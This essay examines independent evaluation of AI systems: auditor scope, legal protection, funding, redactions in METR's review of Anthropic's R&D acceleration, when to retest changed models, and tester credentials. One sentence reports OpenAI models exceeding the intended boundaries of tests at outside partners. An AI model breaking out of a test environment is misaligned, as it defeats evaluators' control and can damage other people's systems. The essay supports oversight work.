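Brundage and colleagues would give auditors more freedom, letting them define their own measures and criteria and change the scope as problems emerge. Besides released products, auditors would examine how the company uses AI internally, protects its models from theft and makes safety decisions. The risks in scope would include misuse, unintended behaviour, weak information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. No single evaluator is likely to have all the necessary skills, so the paper suggests using subcontractors and consortia.

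The international network's document is much narrower. It deliberately leaves out attempts to break through safeguards, tests of AI agents, studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, and tests of how models tend to behave. It also leaves out the interpretation of results. A new organisation could learn from it how to run a benchmark properly, but would need other guidance on most of what worries people about frontier models.

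### Protection from lawsuits

An outsider who tries to make a public model misbehave may be breaking its terms of service. The developer could close the account or sue, and the threat alone might keep a small research group from publishing. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop organised by Stanford, MIT and Princeton where experts said legal protections were needed.

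Under the EU code, signatories agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing a model and publishing what they find. To be protected, evaluators must, among other things, avoid deliberately disrupting the service, misusing confidential user data or endangering public safety. They must also follow the developer's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. That procedure may delay publication by at most 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

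Brundage and colleagues similarly call for safe harbours, which are legal protections for people who meet stated conditions. These would cover good-faith research and auditing that follows established best practices, without leaving a "liability gap". Avoiding that gap matters because a developer can promise not to sue an evaluator but cannot waive a bystander's rights. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had exceeded the intended boundaries of tests at two outside partners. An evaluation contract should therefore state who checks the test environment, who insures against damage to other people's systems, and who pays if the insurance falls short. Whoever controls the environment would most naturally have the duty to check it.

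### Who should pay?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture tests that principle. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Accenture staff will work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, an arrangement known as embedded evaluation.

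Accenture has annual revenue of around $70 billion, so it could afford to lose its contract with Anthropic. A small non-profit that lost such a contract might have to dismiss half its staff. But Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, and a frightening report could hurt that business. The Accenture staff most likely to worry about losing the contract are those whose jobs depend on it.

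An evaluator that refuses fees from AI developers can still have financial ties to them. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of the non-profit's 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. All of this money was unrestricted donations, and Transluce received nothing directly from AI developers as organisations. The policy is designed to be consistent with an AEF-1 requirement that evaluators publish and implement a conflict-of-interest policy. It allows Transluce to carry out paid evaluations if it discloses them, though Transluce had not done any when the policy was last updated. Transluce will not accept funding that gives a funder editorial control.

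A reader may still reasonably worry about that 38%, especially since the donors' wealth may depend on the success of the companies Transluce examines. The disclosure at least lets readers discuss the problem with figures.

The argument for developer fees is that the companies creating the risk should pay for the testing, and they can start immediately. Brundage and colleagues accept private auditors but want companies to disclose financial relationships, use standard terms that stop them from shopping for a lenient auditor, and observe waiting periods when people move between industry and auditing. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

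Anthropic agrees that there is no settled system. When it announced the partnership, the company said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). In a pooled fund, developers would pay a levy and an independent board would assign evaluators. If five developers contributed equally, one that left because it disliked a report would reduce the fund's income by a fifth, rather than withdrawing the whole fee as a client can when it dismisses its only evaluator.

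Germany's TÜV inspection bodies are a precedent. They grew out of associations that boiler owners formed in the nineteenth century to prevent explosions. An article in Tech Policy Press uses TÜV as a model for independent assessments of general-purpose AI and argues that the institutions should exist before the first disaster. However, developers might capture the fund's board or agree among themselves to discourage close scrutiny. Limiting their seats and publishing the board's assignments would help, although a small industry with a lot of money will always have ways to influence the board.

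Public funding frees evaluators from financial dependence on developers, and governments can also compel developers to grant access. But public funding exposes evaluators to budget cuts and political pressure, and public bodies may struggle to match developers' salaries. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence, and do not want the world to rely entirely on governments' expertise and agility. Evaluators funded by both developers and governments would arguably be harder to silence than those funded by only one, because the two have different reasons to interfere.

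Changing who pays evaluators would leave a more basic problem, which is that even unpaid evaluators need the developer's invitation. The best argument for a pooled fund is that its board could choose evaluators as well as pay them. A Massachusetts Senate proposal would require big developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. That would make evaluation compulsory, but if "hire" has its ordinary meaning, developers would still choose their own evaluators.

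### Who controls the report?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But in October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the discussions, reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival.

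Reuters also reported that, as possible precautions, company employees might watch the embedded evaluators at work, and an evaluator embedded at one company might not be allowed to work at another at the same time. These precautions could protect secrets, but both would have drawbacks. An engineer is less likely to admit a safety problem to an evaluator while a colleague from the legal department is in the room. Evaluators who see only one company cannot compare its practices with a competitor's, and restricting them to one company would further limit an already small supply of evaluators.

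Editorial control can mean correcting a report's errors, withholding parts of it, delaying it or changing its conclusions, and a good contract would treat each separately. Brundage and colleagues think companies should be able to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. They accept that the public may see only a summary or a redacted version, but think the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators should get the full report. The EU code's 30-day limit concerns delay. Neither their proposal nor the code's limit gives a developer the right to soften a conclusion it dislikes.

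For its work at Anthropic, METR also negotiated the right to disclose redactions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was missing. Without this modest right, readers might not know that a report was incomplete. For METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and the unredacted drafts, so METR could judge whether the redactions were misleading.

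### METR at Anthropic

The arrangement faced a serious test in autumn 2026, when METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because AI that helps build better AI could make progress too fast for safety work to keep up.

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked from 12 August to 29 October, for a total of roughly 28 person-weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens (the units in which developers measure and sell model use), which METR mostly used for data analysis. Anthropic also gave METR employee-like access during the project. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees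 Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that this included company equipment and workspace for six people.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that the gap might exist because the figures understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely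 to benchmarks than other developers do.

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but stressed that this was substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would progress at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI, instead of twice its old speed.

The assessment also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In the public version of its August risk report, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described an overall speedup above two as plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

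Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two and the company thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But "about two" would have been much more informative, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either figure. METR concluded that the report had understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this on 5 November, sixteen weeks after that date, which is a long delay for a finding about an early warning threshold.

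### What readers can verify

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

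| Question | What a reader can examine | What a reader has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Did METR look hard enough? | The length of the project, the number of interviews and the kinds of data | That Anthropic did not withhold anything important from METR |
| Has progress sped up? | METR's estimates, their uncertainty and the effect of other analysis choices | The internal evidence that METR used to interpret them |
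| Is AI the main cause? | METR's guess of 80% and its warning about it | Most of the evidence that would help a reader agree or disagree |
| Did the August report understate the acceleration? | The public wording and METR's reasons for objecting | The full private version |
| Were the redactions necessary? | Anthropic's stated reason and METR's list of what is missing | That the missing facts would really help competitors |

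A reader therefore has good evidence of what METR believes but cannot repeat most of the reasoning. This is a bigger limitation than it would be in an ordinary audit, because another competent group might have reached a different number from the same material. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it.

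METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic is some reassurance. In May, METR (2026) had already published a review concluding that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It found, for example, that a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic then gave METR more access, which it probably would not have done if it wanted only flattering reviews. But two episodes involving one company do not show what would happen to an evaluator whose findings threatened a major release.

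### How much secrecy is justified?

Anthropic said its redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. This argument deserves more weight than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets. If METR's report explained how to double the speed of AI research, publishing it could spread the danger METR was investigating. A company would also have a strong reason to show evaluators less if it knew they would publish whatever they saw.

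The same facts are commercially valuable, so the safety argument also serves the company's interests. Reuters noted that the information evaluators need to judge a model's risk can overlap with what developers regard as crucial intellectual property. Anthropic and OpenAI may also be seeking huge stock market valuations, which would give them more reason to care how an outsider describes their progress. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can tell whether a given redaction protects the public or mainly protects the company.

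A third party could decide disputed cases. An expert with no stake in either organisation would read both versions, and the developer would have to justify each contested cut. For the most serious risks, a regulator would be better, since it could act on the full report as well as read it. Developers may object that this adds people who could leak the secret, but one or two readers in a secure room add little risk compared with the many employees who already know it.

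Redactions could also expire. A detail about how Anthropic trained its models in October 2026 might help a competitor a great deal that winter but very little two years later. The contract could set a date on which each redacted passage becomes public unless the developer persuades the third party that publishing it would still be dangerous. METR's readers could then eventually check whether the hidden evidence supported its estimate, and Anthropic would know in advance that someone would check.

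## When must a system be tested again?

Outside evaluators can spend months testing a model that its developer replaces soon afterwards. The insurer has the same problem but less control over it, because it rents its language model from a supplier. The insurer's test results can therefore become outdated even if its own staff change nothing.

### What makes a result stale

| What changes | Example | How the insurer would find out |
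|---|---|---|
| The insurer's own software | Release 4.2 replaces Release 4.1 | Its change log |
| A prompt or tool | Somebody adds "be brief" to the model's instructions | Its change log, if staff record edits to wording |
| The supplier's model | The supplier updates the model but keeps its name | A notice from the supplier, or a change in the outputs |
| The incoming data (data drift) | A wet winter brings many more flood claims | Statistics on incoming claims |
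| The right answer (concept drift) | A court rules that insurers must cover a kind of storm damage they used to reject | Its lawyers, or experienced handlers who decide new claims afresh |
| The use | Managers start putting business claims through the system | Usage logs, or asking the managers |

Data drift can make a system miss its target even if the system gets no worse at any particular task. Suppose 5% of the insurer's recommended rejections are wrong for fire claims and 15% for flood claims. If floods account for 20% of recommended rejections, 7% are wrong overall, and the system meets its target of 90% correct. If a wet winter raises the flood share to 60%, 11% are wrong and the system misses the target, although the model hasn't changed.

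Concept drift is harder to detect. The insurer can spot a rise in flood claims by counting them, but the claims may look the same before and after a court ruling. A fixed set of test claims won't reveal the problem either, because its answer key is as out of date as the system. Somebody who knows the new law has to correct the key first.

### What the actuaries advise

The last main section of the International Actuarial Association's testing paper covers what happens after release. The association encourages actuaries to keep testing models with automated procedures, watch for both kinds of drift, and set up alerts for unusual data or results. They should also track accuracy and fairness over time, collect feedback from the people affected, keep every version traceable, and plan how to retire old models.

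The list of activities is sensible, but it settles very little in advance. The Association does not specify how large a change in accuracy should trigger an alert, which changes call for a new test, or who can take a model out of use. It mentions an interval only for protocols on periodic retraining, which actuaries could set "annually or less frequently" depending on the model's risk, the supply of new data and changes in regulation. A year is a long time for the insurer, whose supplier might replace the model twice in that time. In this section, the Association also assumes that the actuary's own organisation controls the model, and it does not discuss updates by a supplier.

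The Association suggests using feedback to correct the training data, but many customers whose claims are wrongly rejected never complain. If the insurer treats their silence as agreement, it will retrain the model on its own mistakes. Every month, the insurer should therefore also have experienced handlers decide a random sample of recent rejections again from scratch, whether or not the customers complained.

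### A plan for changes, agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has the most developed rules on retesting. A manufacturer generally needs the FDA's permission before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. AI developers may want to retrain a model several times a year, and filing a new application each time would be slow.

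A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a manufacturer make planned changes to a device without a new application. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that Congress explicitly authorised the FDA in 2022 to accept such plans.

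The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), calls for the same three parts as the December 2024 version, which explains them in detail.

The *description of modifications* lists a limited number of specific changes. The manufacturer states how often it expects to make them, whether software will apply them automatically, and whether every device will receive the same changes.

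The manufacturer explains in the *modification protocol* how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and inform users. It sets the acceptance criteria in advance. If a change fails them, the manufacturer records the failure and does not make the change. It may test again only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

The protocol should compare each new version with the original device as well as with the previous version, because small losses add up. If each update were allowed to be one percentage point less accurate than the last, accuracy could fall by five points over five updates, even though no version was much less accurate than the one before.

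The *impact assessment* covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect each other, and their combined effect.

A planned change must keep the device within its intended use. Suitable changes include improving measured performance, accepting the same kind of input from new equipment, and adapting the device to a subgroup of the patients it already serves. The FDA uses hypothetical devices to show which changes qualify and which do not.

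| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor that raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps the detection rate within the planned margin | A claim that the retrained model can predict instability before it starts |
| Software that analyses photographs of skin lesions | Use on smartphones whose cameras meet the planned specification | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or by patients themselves |
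| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition, tested as planned | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

The ventilator example shows how strict the approach is. The manufacturer had planned the change but had to use a different method for determining the right answers. Because the FDA had not reviewed that method, its earlier permission no longer covered the change.

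An authorised plan has legal force, although the guidance itself is not binding. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction. The August 2025 version of the guidance also has a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

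Other countries may adopt similar rules. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum finalised principles for these plans, covering medical software in general. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) reports that the principles also assume the developer will keep the original intended use.

### Substantial modification in the European Union

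The EU's AI Act has a comparable rule for "high-risk" systems, which must pass a conformity assessment before they go on the market. The provider needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications.

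Both approaches reward planning. The FDA reviews the plan before the manufacturer can use it. Under the AI Act, however, many providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so the same company may write the plan and decide whether a later change fits it.

The EU definition is also hard to apply, because a provider often cannot tell whether an unplanned change has affected compliance, for example with the Act's accuracy requirement, until it has run some tests. The provider therefore needs a quick test to decide whether to run a longer one.

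The insurer's system probably falls outside these rules, because the Act's high-risk list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but not home insurance claims. A company that uses a high-risk system should be careful about adapting it, because it can take on the provider's legal duties if it makes a substantial modification.

### Models the buyer cannot inspect

A change control plan works well when the manufacturer controls the model, but is less useful when a supplier does, because the manufacturer cannot plan tests for specific changes it does not know about.

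In an August discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the FDA (2026) asks how device manufacturers could detect and respond to updates to a model that another company built. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device even if it didn't build the underlying model. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors it closely afterwards. This would be risky unless the manufacturer can reliably detect updates.

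The paper describes a possible voluntary programme in which model developers would give the FDA confidential information about their models (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). This could help a regulator judge a model whose workings the device manufacturer cannot see. The programme is only an idea for now, because the paper is neither draft nor final guidance (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*).

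American bank regulators address purchased models in SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. They acknowledge that a bank may not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology, but still consider it sound practice to validate the product. The bank should understand the model's design, development data and performance, and keep comparing its outputs with what happened. This is good advice for the insurer too, although SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and does not mention asking vendors for notice of changes.

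Under the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56, Modeling*, an actuary who relies on someone else's model but has limited ability to understand it should disclose how much they rely on it. The actuary should also make a reasonable attempt to learn the model's original purpose, general operation, main sensitivities, strengths and limitations.

The standard is less definite about changes. It lists a change to the model or its operating environment among the factors that may affect how much an actuary does to reduce risk. It also suggests, but does not require, comparing a model's output with earlier runs, which could expose an unannounced update.

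The insurer can fill some of these gaps in its contract with the supplier. The most useful term would give it access to a fixed version, which the supplier promises not to alter under the same name. Other terms could require:

- 60 days' notice before the supplier withdraws or changes a version, including its safety filters and default settings;
- a period in which both the old and new versions are available;
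- a version number in every response, so that the insurer can log which model handled each claim; and
- permission to test the model and show the results to reviewers and regulators.

The supplier will reasonably want an exception for urgent security fixes, but it could still tell the insurer about them within a day. A small insurer may not be able to negotiate any of these terms with a large AI company, and would then depend on its own tests to notice a change.

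### When the supplier replaces the language model

Suppose the supplier gives the insurer 60 days' notice that it will replace the model behind Release 4.2 with a newer one. A full review takes weeks, and the insurer does not want to start one for a model it could reject on the first day, so it uses three levels of testing.

| Level | Trigger | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Regression test | Any change to the model, prompts, tools or settings; also every Monday, even if nothing has changed | Run 300 fixed claims and compare the recommendations with saved ones |
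| Subgroup test | A new version from the supplier, 13 or more changed recommendations in the regression test, or a marked shift in the mix of claims | Compare old and new versions on recent claims, group by group; if there is no new version, check a fresh sample from the groups that have grown |
| Full review | A replacement model, a new use, a worse result for any group, or live errors above the limit | Repeat the original test, including the handlers, with independent validation |

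A regression test checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. The insurer first needs to know how much the recommendations vary by chance. It runs the existing system on the 300 claims ten times and finds that an average of 6 recommendations per run differ from the saved ones. If these differences are independent, 13 or more would occur by chance in fewer than 1% of runs. With an alarm threshold of 13, the Monday test would raise a false alarm roughly once every two years.

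The new model changes the recommendation on 31 of the 300 claims. It corrects 16 errors and introduces 15 others, so the number of correct recommendations rises only from 279 to 280. Someone who saw only those totals would think that almost nothing had changed.

The insurer next runs the subgroup test, using both versions on 4,000 recent claims. Experienced handlers need to decide again only the 240 claims on which the versions disagree. Where the versions agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those claims cannot show which version is better. This example assumes that one version is right in each disagreement. If two handlers each spend fifteen minutes on each of the 240 claims, they need 120 hours in total, compared with 2,000 hours for the full set.

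| | Aged 65 and over | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Versions disagree | 90 | 150 |
| Old version right | 58 | 60 |
| New version right | 32 | 90 |

The new version makes four fewer errors overall, but 26 more on older customers' claims and 30 fewer on younger customers' claims. If the versions were equally good for older customers, a split at least as uneven as 58 to 32 would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The insurer should not release the new version until it has found and corrected the cause. If it does so by editing the prompt, that is another change, and testing starts again with the 300 fixed claims.

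This comparison shows whether the new version is worse than the old one, but not whether either is good enough. It doesn't reveal errors that both versions make. The insurer should also keep the original release's recommendations on a set of claims, so it can still detect a gradual decline after the supplier withdraws the original model.

A replacement model needs the full review even if it passes both shorter tests, because neither includes the handlers. The handlers have learned to spot the old model's typical mistakes, such as misreading dates on repair bills. The new model may make different mistakes and justify them more persuasively. If the handlers then overturn fewer wrong recommendations, more customers could lose valid claims even though the model has improved.

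If the review is not finished within the 60 days, the insurer can have handlers decide claims without the system's recommendations. This would be slow and expensive, so the insurer has a good reason to negotiate a longer notice period.

### By the calendar or after a change?

An organisation can retest on fixed dates or in response to events. Fixed dates are easy for an outsider to check, and they do not depend on anyone noticing a change or admitting that it matters. If only significant changes trigger a retest, a team that wants to avoid a review can describe almost any update as minor.

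However, problems can start at any time between scheduled tests. Suppose a silent update raises wrongful rejections from 40 a year to 200. With a yearly test, the problem would last six months on average before the insurer checked for it, causing about 80 extra wrongful rejections. If the Monday test detected the problem, the average would be between one and two extra wrongful rejections. Yearly reviews can also waste effort when a simple system has not changed and its data have not drifted.

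Testing after events focuses effort on what has changed, but it misses changes that nobody notices. In SR 26-2, the bank regulators set no testing interval and let each bank decide how to balance event-based and periodic testing. The FDA's discussion paper includes both approaches among its options for monitoring, with periodic tests against preset thresholds alongside checks for drift.

The insurer should run its cheap automated tests on a fixed schedule and its expensive full reviews in response to events. It should also set a maximum time between full reviews, perhaps two years, because twenty small prompt edits can each pass the regression test and together produce a very different system.

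The fixed claims need maintenance too. Developers who see the same claims fail every Monday may start adjusting the system to pass them, which would improve the test results more than the service to customers. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers that reuse test data how they will prevent this. The insurer could withhold the individual results from its developers and replace a quarter of the claims each year.

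## Who is qualified to test, and who checks the testers?

Every full review of the claims system needs qualified people, and the insurer may find it hard to identify them. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says he feels bad for clients because they cannot tell from outside whether a company is equipped for this work. People may have impressive LinkedIn profiles but no experience of doing it. According to Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, which quotes Brown, a very large company looking for help calls one of a handful of recognised names. A mid-sized insurer may not know whom to call.

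An outside body can vouch for a person, a method or a firm, and each leaves something unchecked.

| What the body vouches for | What it examines | What can still go wrong for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Whether a tester has passed an exam or has enough experience | The firm sends somebody else |
| A method | Whether the steps of, say, a bias audit follow a published standard | A careless tester applies the method to the wrong claims |
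| A firm | Its staff, methods and quality controls | The firm gives this job to its weakest team |

### Certificates for people

ISTQB's certificate in AI testing is evidence of what a person knows. Its syllabus, by Dussa-Zieger and colleagues, allots 19.5 hours of teaching, including more than six on machine learning and 3.25 on a chapter that covers the testing of generative AI along with other topics. The certificate is also intended for project managers and IT directors who want a basic understanding, so a holder may never have tested an AI system at work. The syllabus includes practical exercises, such as exploring how a language model behaves, but candidates may study alone, and a multiple-choice exam cannot show whether they did the exercises.

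The insurer should also ask when a tester passed the exam, because the syllabus has two versions. ISTQB released the first in October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and the second in April 2026.

AI auditors can choose among several certificates. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) describes how BABL AI and ForHumanity each run their own programmes to train and certify auditors. The International Association of Privacy Professionals offers a certificate in AI governance, a broader subject that includes law and policy. An organisation that teaches the course, sets the exam and awards the certificate has little reason to fail many of its customers. One person who works in AI assurance told the researchers that some certificates imply real ability and others "just look nice", and that it is hard to tell them apart.

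The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) acknowledges that the quality of existing certificates is hard to establish. It adds that none comes from an organisation accredited by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), the national body that checks whether testing and certifying organisations are competent.

### Approved methods

Certifying a method means checking the procedure a testing firm uses, such as its steps for measuring bias. This is still rare for AI. The British Standards Institution (BSI) sells a service that tests a client's algorithms, models and datasets. It bases the tests on published technical standards, including ISO/IEC 24027 for bias, so that the results are consistent and repeatable. The government suggests that somebody could develop a certificate against ISO/IEC 24027 in future, so the BSI service shows what a certified method might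 look like but is not yet an example of one.

Certification can be slow. Approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, took six months to a year on average in a 2021 survey that the government cites. Testing firms also combine methods differently for each client, and a certificate might lead people to think that experts agree on a method when they do not.

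Even a consistent method may measure the wrong thing. The government quotes a World Privacy Forum report that found as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. If a certified bias audit compared only overall approval rates, every auditor could miss the same wrongly rejected claims.

### Accredited firms

CREST, the security industry's membership body, launched its Security Testing of AI standard and accreditation on 25 August 2026. It covers firms that test systems built on generative AI and language models. According to Tarre (2026), in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, CREST assesses a firm's technical expertise, staff competence, methods, tools and quality controls, as well as how it identifies AI-specific risks and the evidence behind its conclusions.

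The standard covers the model, its instructions, data sources, memory and tools, the software that coordinates them, and any other systems that its outputs affect. For the insurer, that would include the document reader and the software that sends payments. This scope is broader than that of much of the actuaries' advice. But the standard concerns security, so CREST's accreditation does not show that a firm can judge whether claims decisions are accurate or fair.

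Firms do not have to be CREST members to apply for the new accreditation, but they must already hold CREST's accreditation for penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems) or apply for both accreditations together, as Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* explains. Buyers could easily confuse the new accreditation with the one CREST introduced in July for firms that *use* AI in their penetration tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* lists the first ten firms to receive the July accreditation, but being listed there is not evidence that a firm can test an AI system.

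In 2021 CREST published a statement on its investigation into breaches at NCC Group, a large security firm, connected with CREST's exams for individual testers. NCC Group accepted CREST's requirements and said there was no evidence that it had known about or condoned the activity, or that any of its candidates had gained an unfair advantage. Both organisations changed their procedures. Exams are useful to buyers only if somebody protects them from leaks and cheating, and a membership body has to do this while depending on the firms it examines.

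### Who checks the certifiers?

If the insurer wants its AI management system certified against ISO/IEC 42001, a certification body audits the insurer, and an accreditation body such as UKAS audits the certification body. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certification body's skills, independence, confidentiality and audit process.

This arrangement helps because a certification body that sells careless audits risks losing its accreditation. The arrangement was still new in September 2025, when the government published its roadmap and UKAS was running a pilot. UKAS describes the work as part of a global project, under the general standard for bodies that certify management systems.

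Esther Mallowah of the accountancy body ICAEW says in *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (ICAEW, 2025) that ISO/IEC 42006 applies only to audits against ISO/IEC 42001. She warns that people sometimes mistake it for a standard on all AI audits.

Accreditation also cannot make a weak standard more demanding. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that a company could meet some of the criteria in ISO/IEC 42001 with very little work or with an enormous amount. Better auditors would apply those criteria more consistently, but a company that did very little work would still pass.

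### What the British government chose

The government considered all three approaches in its roadmap. It wanted to improve a market of more than 500 companies, worth about £1 billion in 2024, whose quality it described as unclear. It decided to start with people. It judged that there were too few technical standards, and too much variation between testing firms' services, for certified methods or accredited firms to deliver their full benefits yet.

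The lack of settled practice also makes it harder to certify people, since an examiner needs to know the right answers. The government partly recognised this, and thought it might be premature to set up a regulated professional body immediately. It decided to begin with a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills each role requires, and an account of the information testers need from clients. A certificate or register would follow, probably for AI auditors first because auditing is relatively mature.

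Under the roadmap's definitions, certification lets people develop expertise in a subject, while a registration body assesses their existing skills and experience against professional standards. Registration suits the insurer better because the insurer needs somebody who has done the work. A registration body can also remove people from its register.

A consortium to do the preparatory work began in June 2026. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, chairs it, and the trade association techUK leads its industry advisory group. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists the same three tasks for the consortium's first year, which runs until about June 2027. The government has therefore decided the order of the steps, but buyers do not yet have a new credential to look for. The code of ethics will be voluntary, and testers who break it cannot be struck off until a register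 exists.

### What practitioners say

Between November 2024 and February 2025, Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners and experts for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two research and advocacy organisations, about whether the field should become a profession. The interviewees included auditors, model evaluators, and people who work on standards or training.

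The interviewees agreed that testers need technical knowledge, an understanding of the law and experience of managing risk. Few people have all three in depth, so most interviewees preferred a team of specialists to one generalist. They disagreed about how to turn these broad skills into specific practices. Some wanted to reserve the word "audit" for work with defined rules and consequences, as in finance, while others used it loosely because clients understood it. One evaluator said that the methods for testing AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. If that is roughly right, a general certificate is weak evidence that somebody can test an agent.

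The interviewees wanted shared standards but worried that bad ones would reduce testing to ticking boxes. Nearly all thought certification or accreditation would help, although they saw several ways it could fail. Experienced people might not bother to get certified, so a certificate could come to mark its holder as a beginner. More dangerously, somebody with a general certificate might assume it qualifies them to approve a medical or financial system. The interviewees expected regulation and market demand to create a profession, but many doubted that governments would regulate much.

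Fifteen interviews can bring out the main arguments but cannot show how common each view is. The interviewees also had interests of their own. Several thought their own organisation was the best one to write the standards, and many said the same about awarding certificates. Groves and colleagues report this and acknowledge that their evidence is partial.

They recommend that the field distinguish the skills every tester needs from those needed for particular sectors and kinds of AI, and certify people in separate tracks. The insurer could then look for one person certified in technical testing and another in insurance law. Standards bodies would write general and specialised standards, and governments would pay for training.

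Groves and colleagues also recommend that assurance reach organisations that buy AI as well as those that build it, and that testers show clients how the work supports their business as well as public accountability. They call for shared ethical norms, but warn that testers may not act on their good intentions when a client wants a quick result. Two interviewees suggested that regulators act against people who violate professional norms. Without some such penalty, whether testers follow a code of ethics depends on their willingness to lose a client.

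### Should evaluators need a licence?

A certificate is usually optional, whereas a licence is a legal permission that a person or firm must have to do certain work. Licensing would solve some problems that voluntary certificates do not.

If an evaluator approves an insurer's claims system and it then wrongly rejects hundreds of claims, the customers might sue the insurer, the model's supplier or the evaluator. According to Fathom, the question of who would be liable is almost entirely unresolved, which discourages evaluators from entering the field and gives insurance companies little basis for covering them. A licensing body could require evaluators to carry insurance and publish standards of practice. A court could then ask whether the evaluator had met those standards, instead of deciding from scratch what a careful evaluator would have done.

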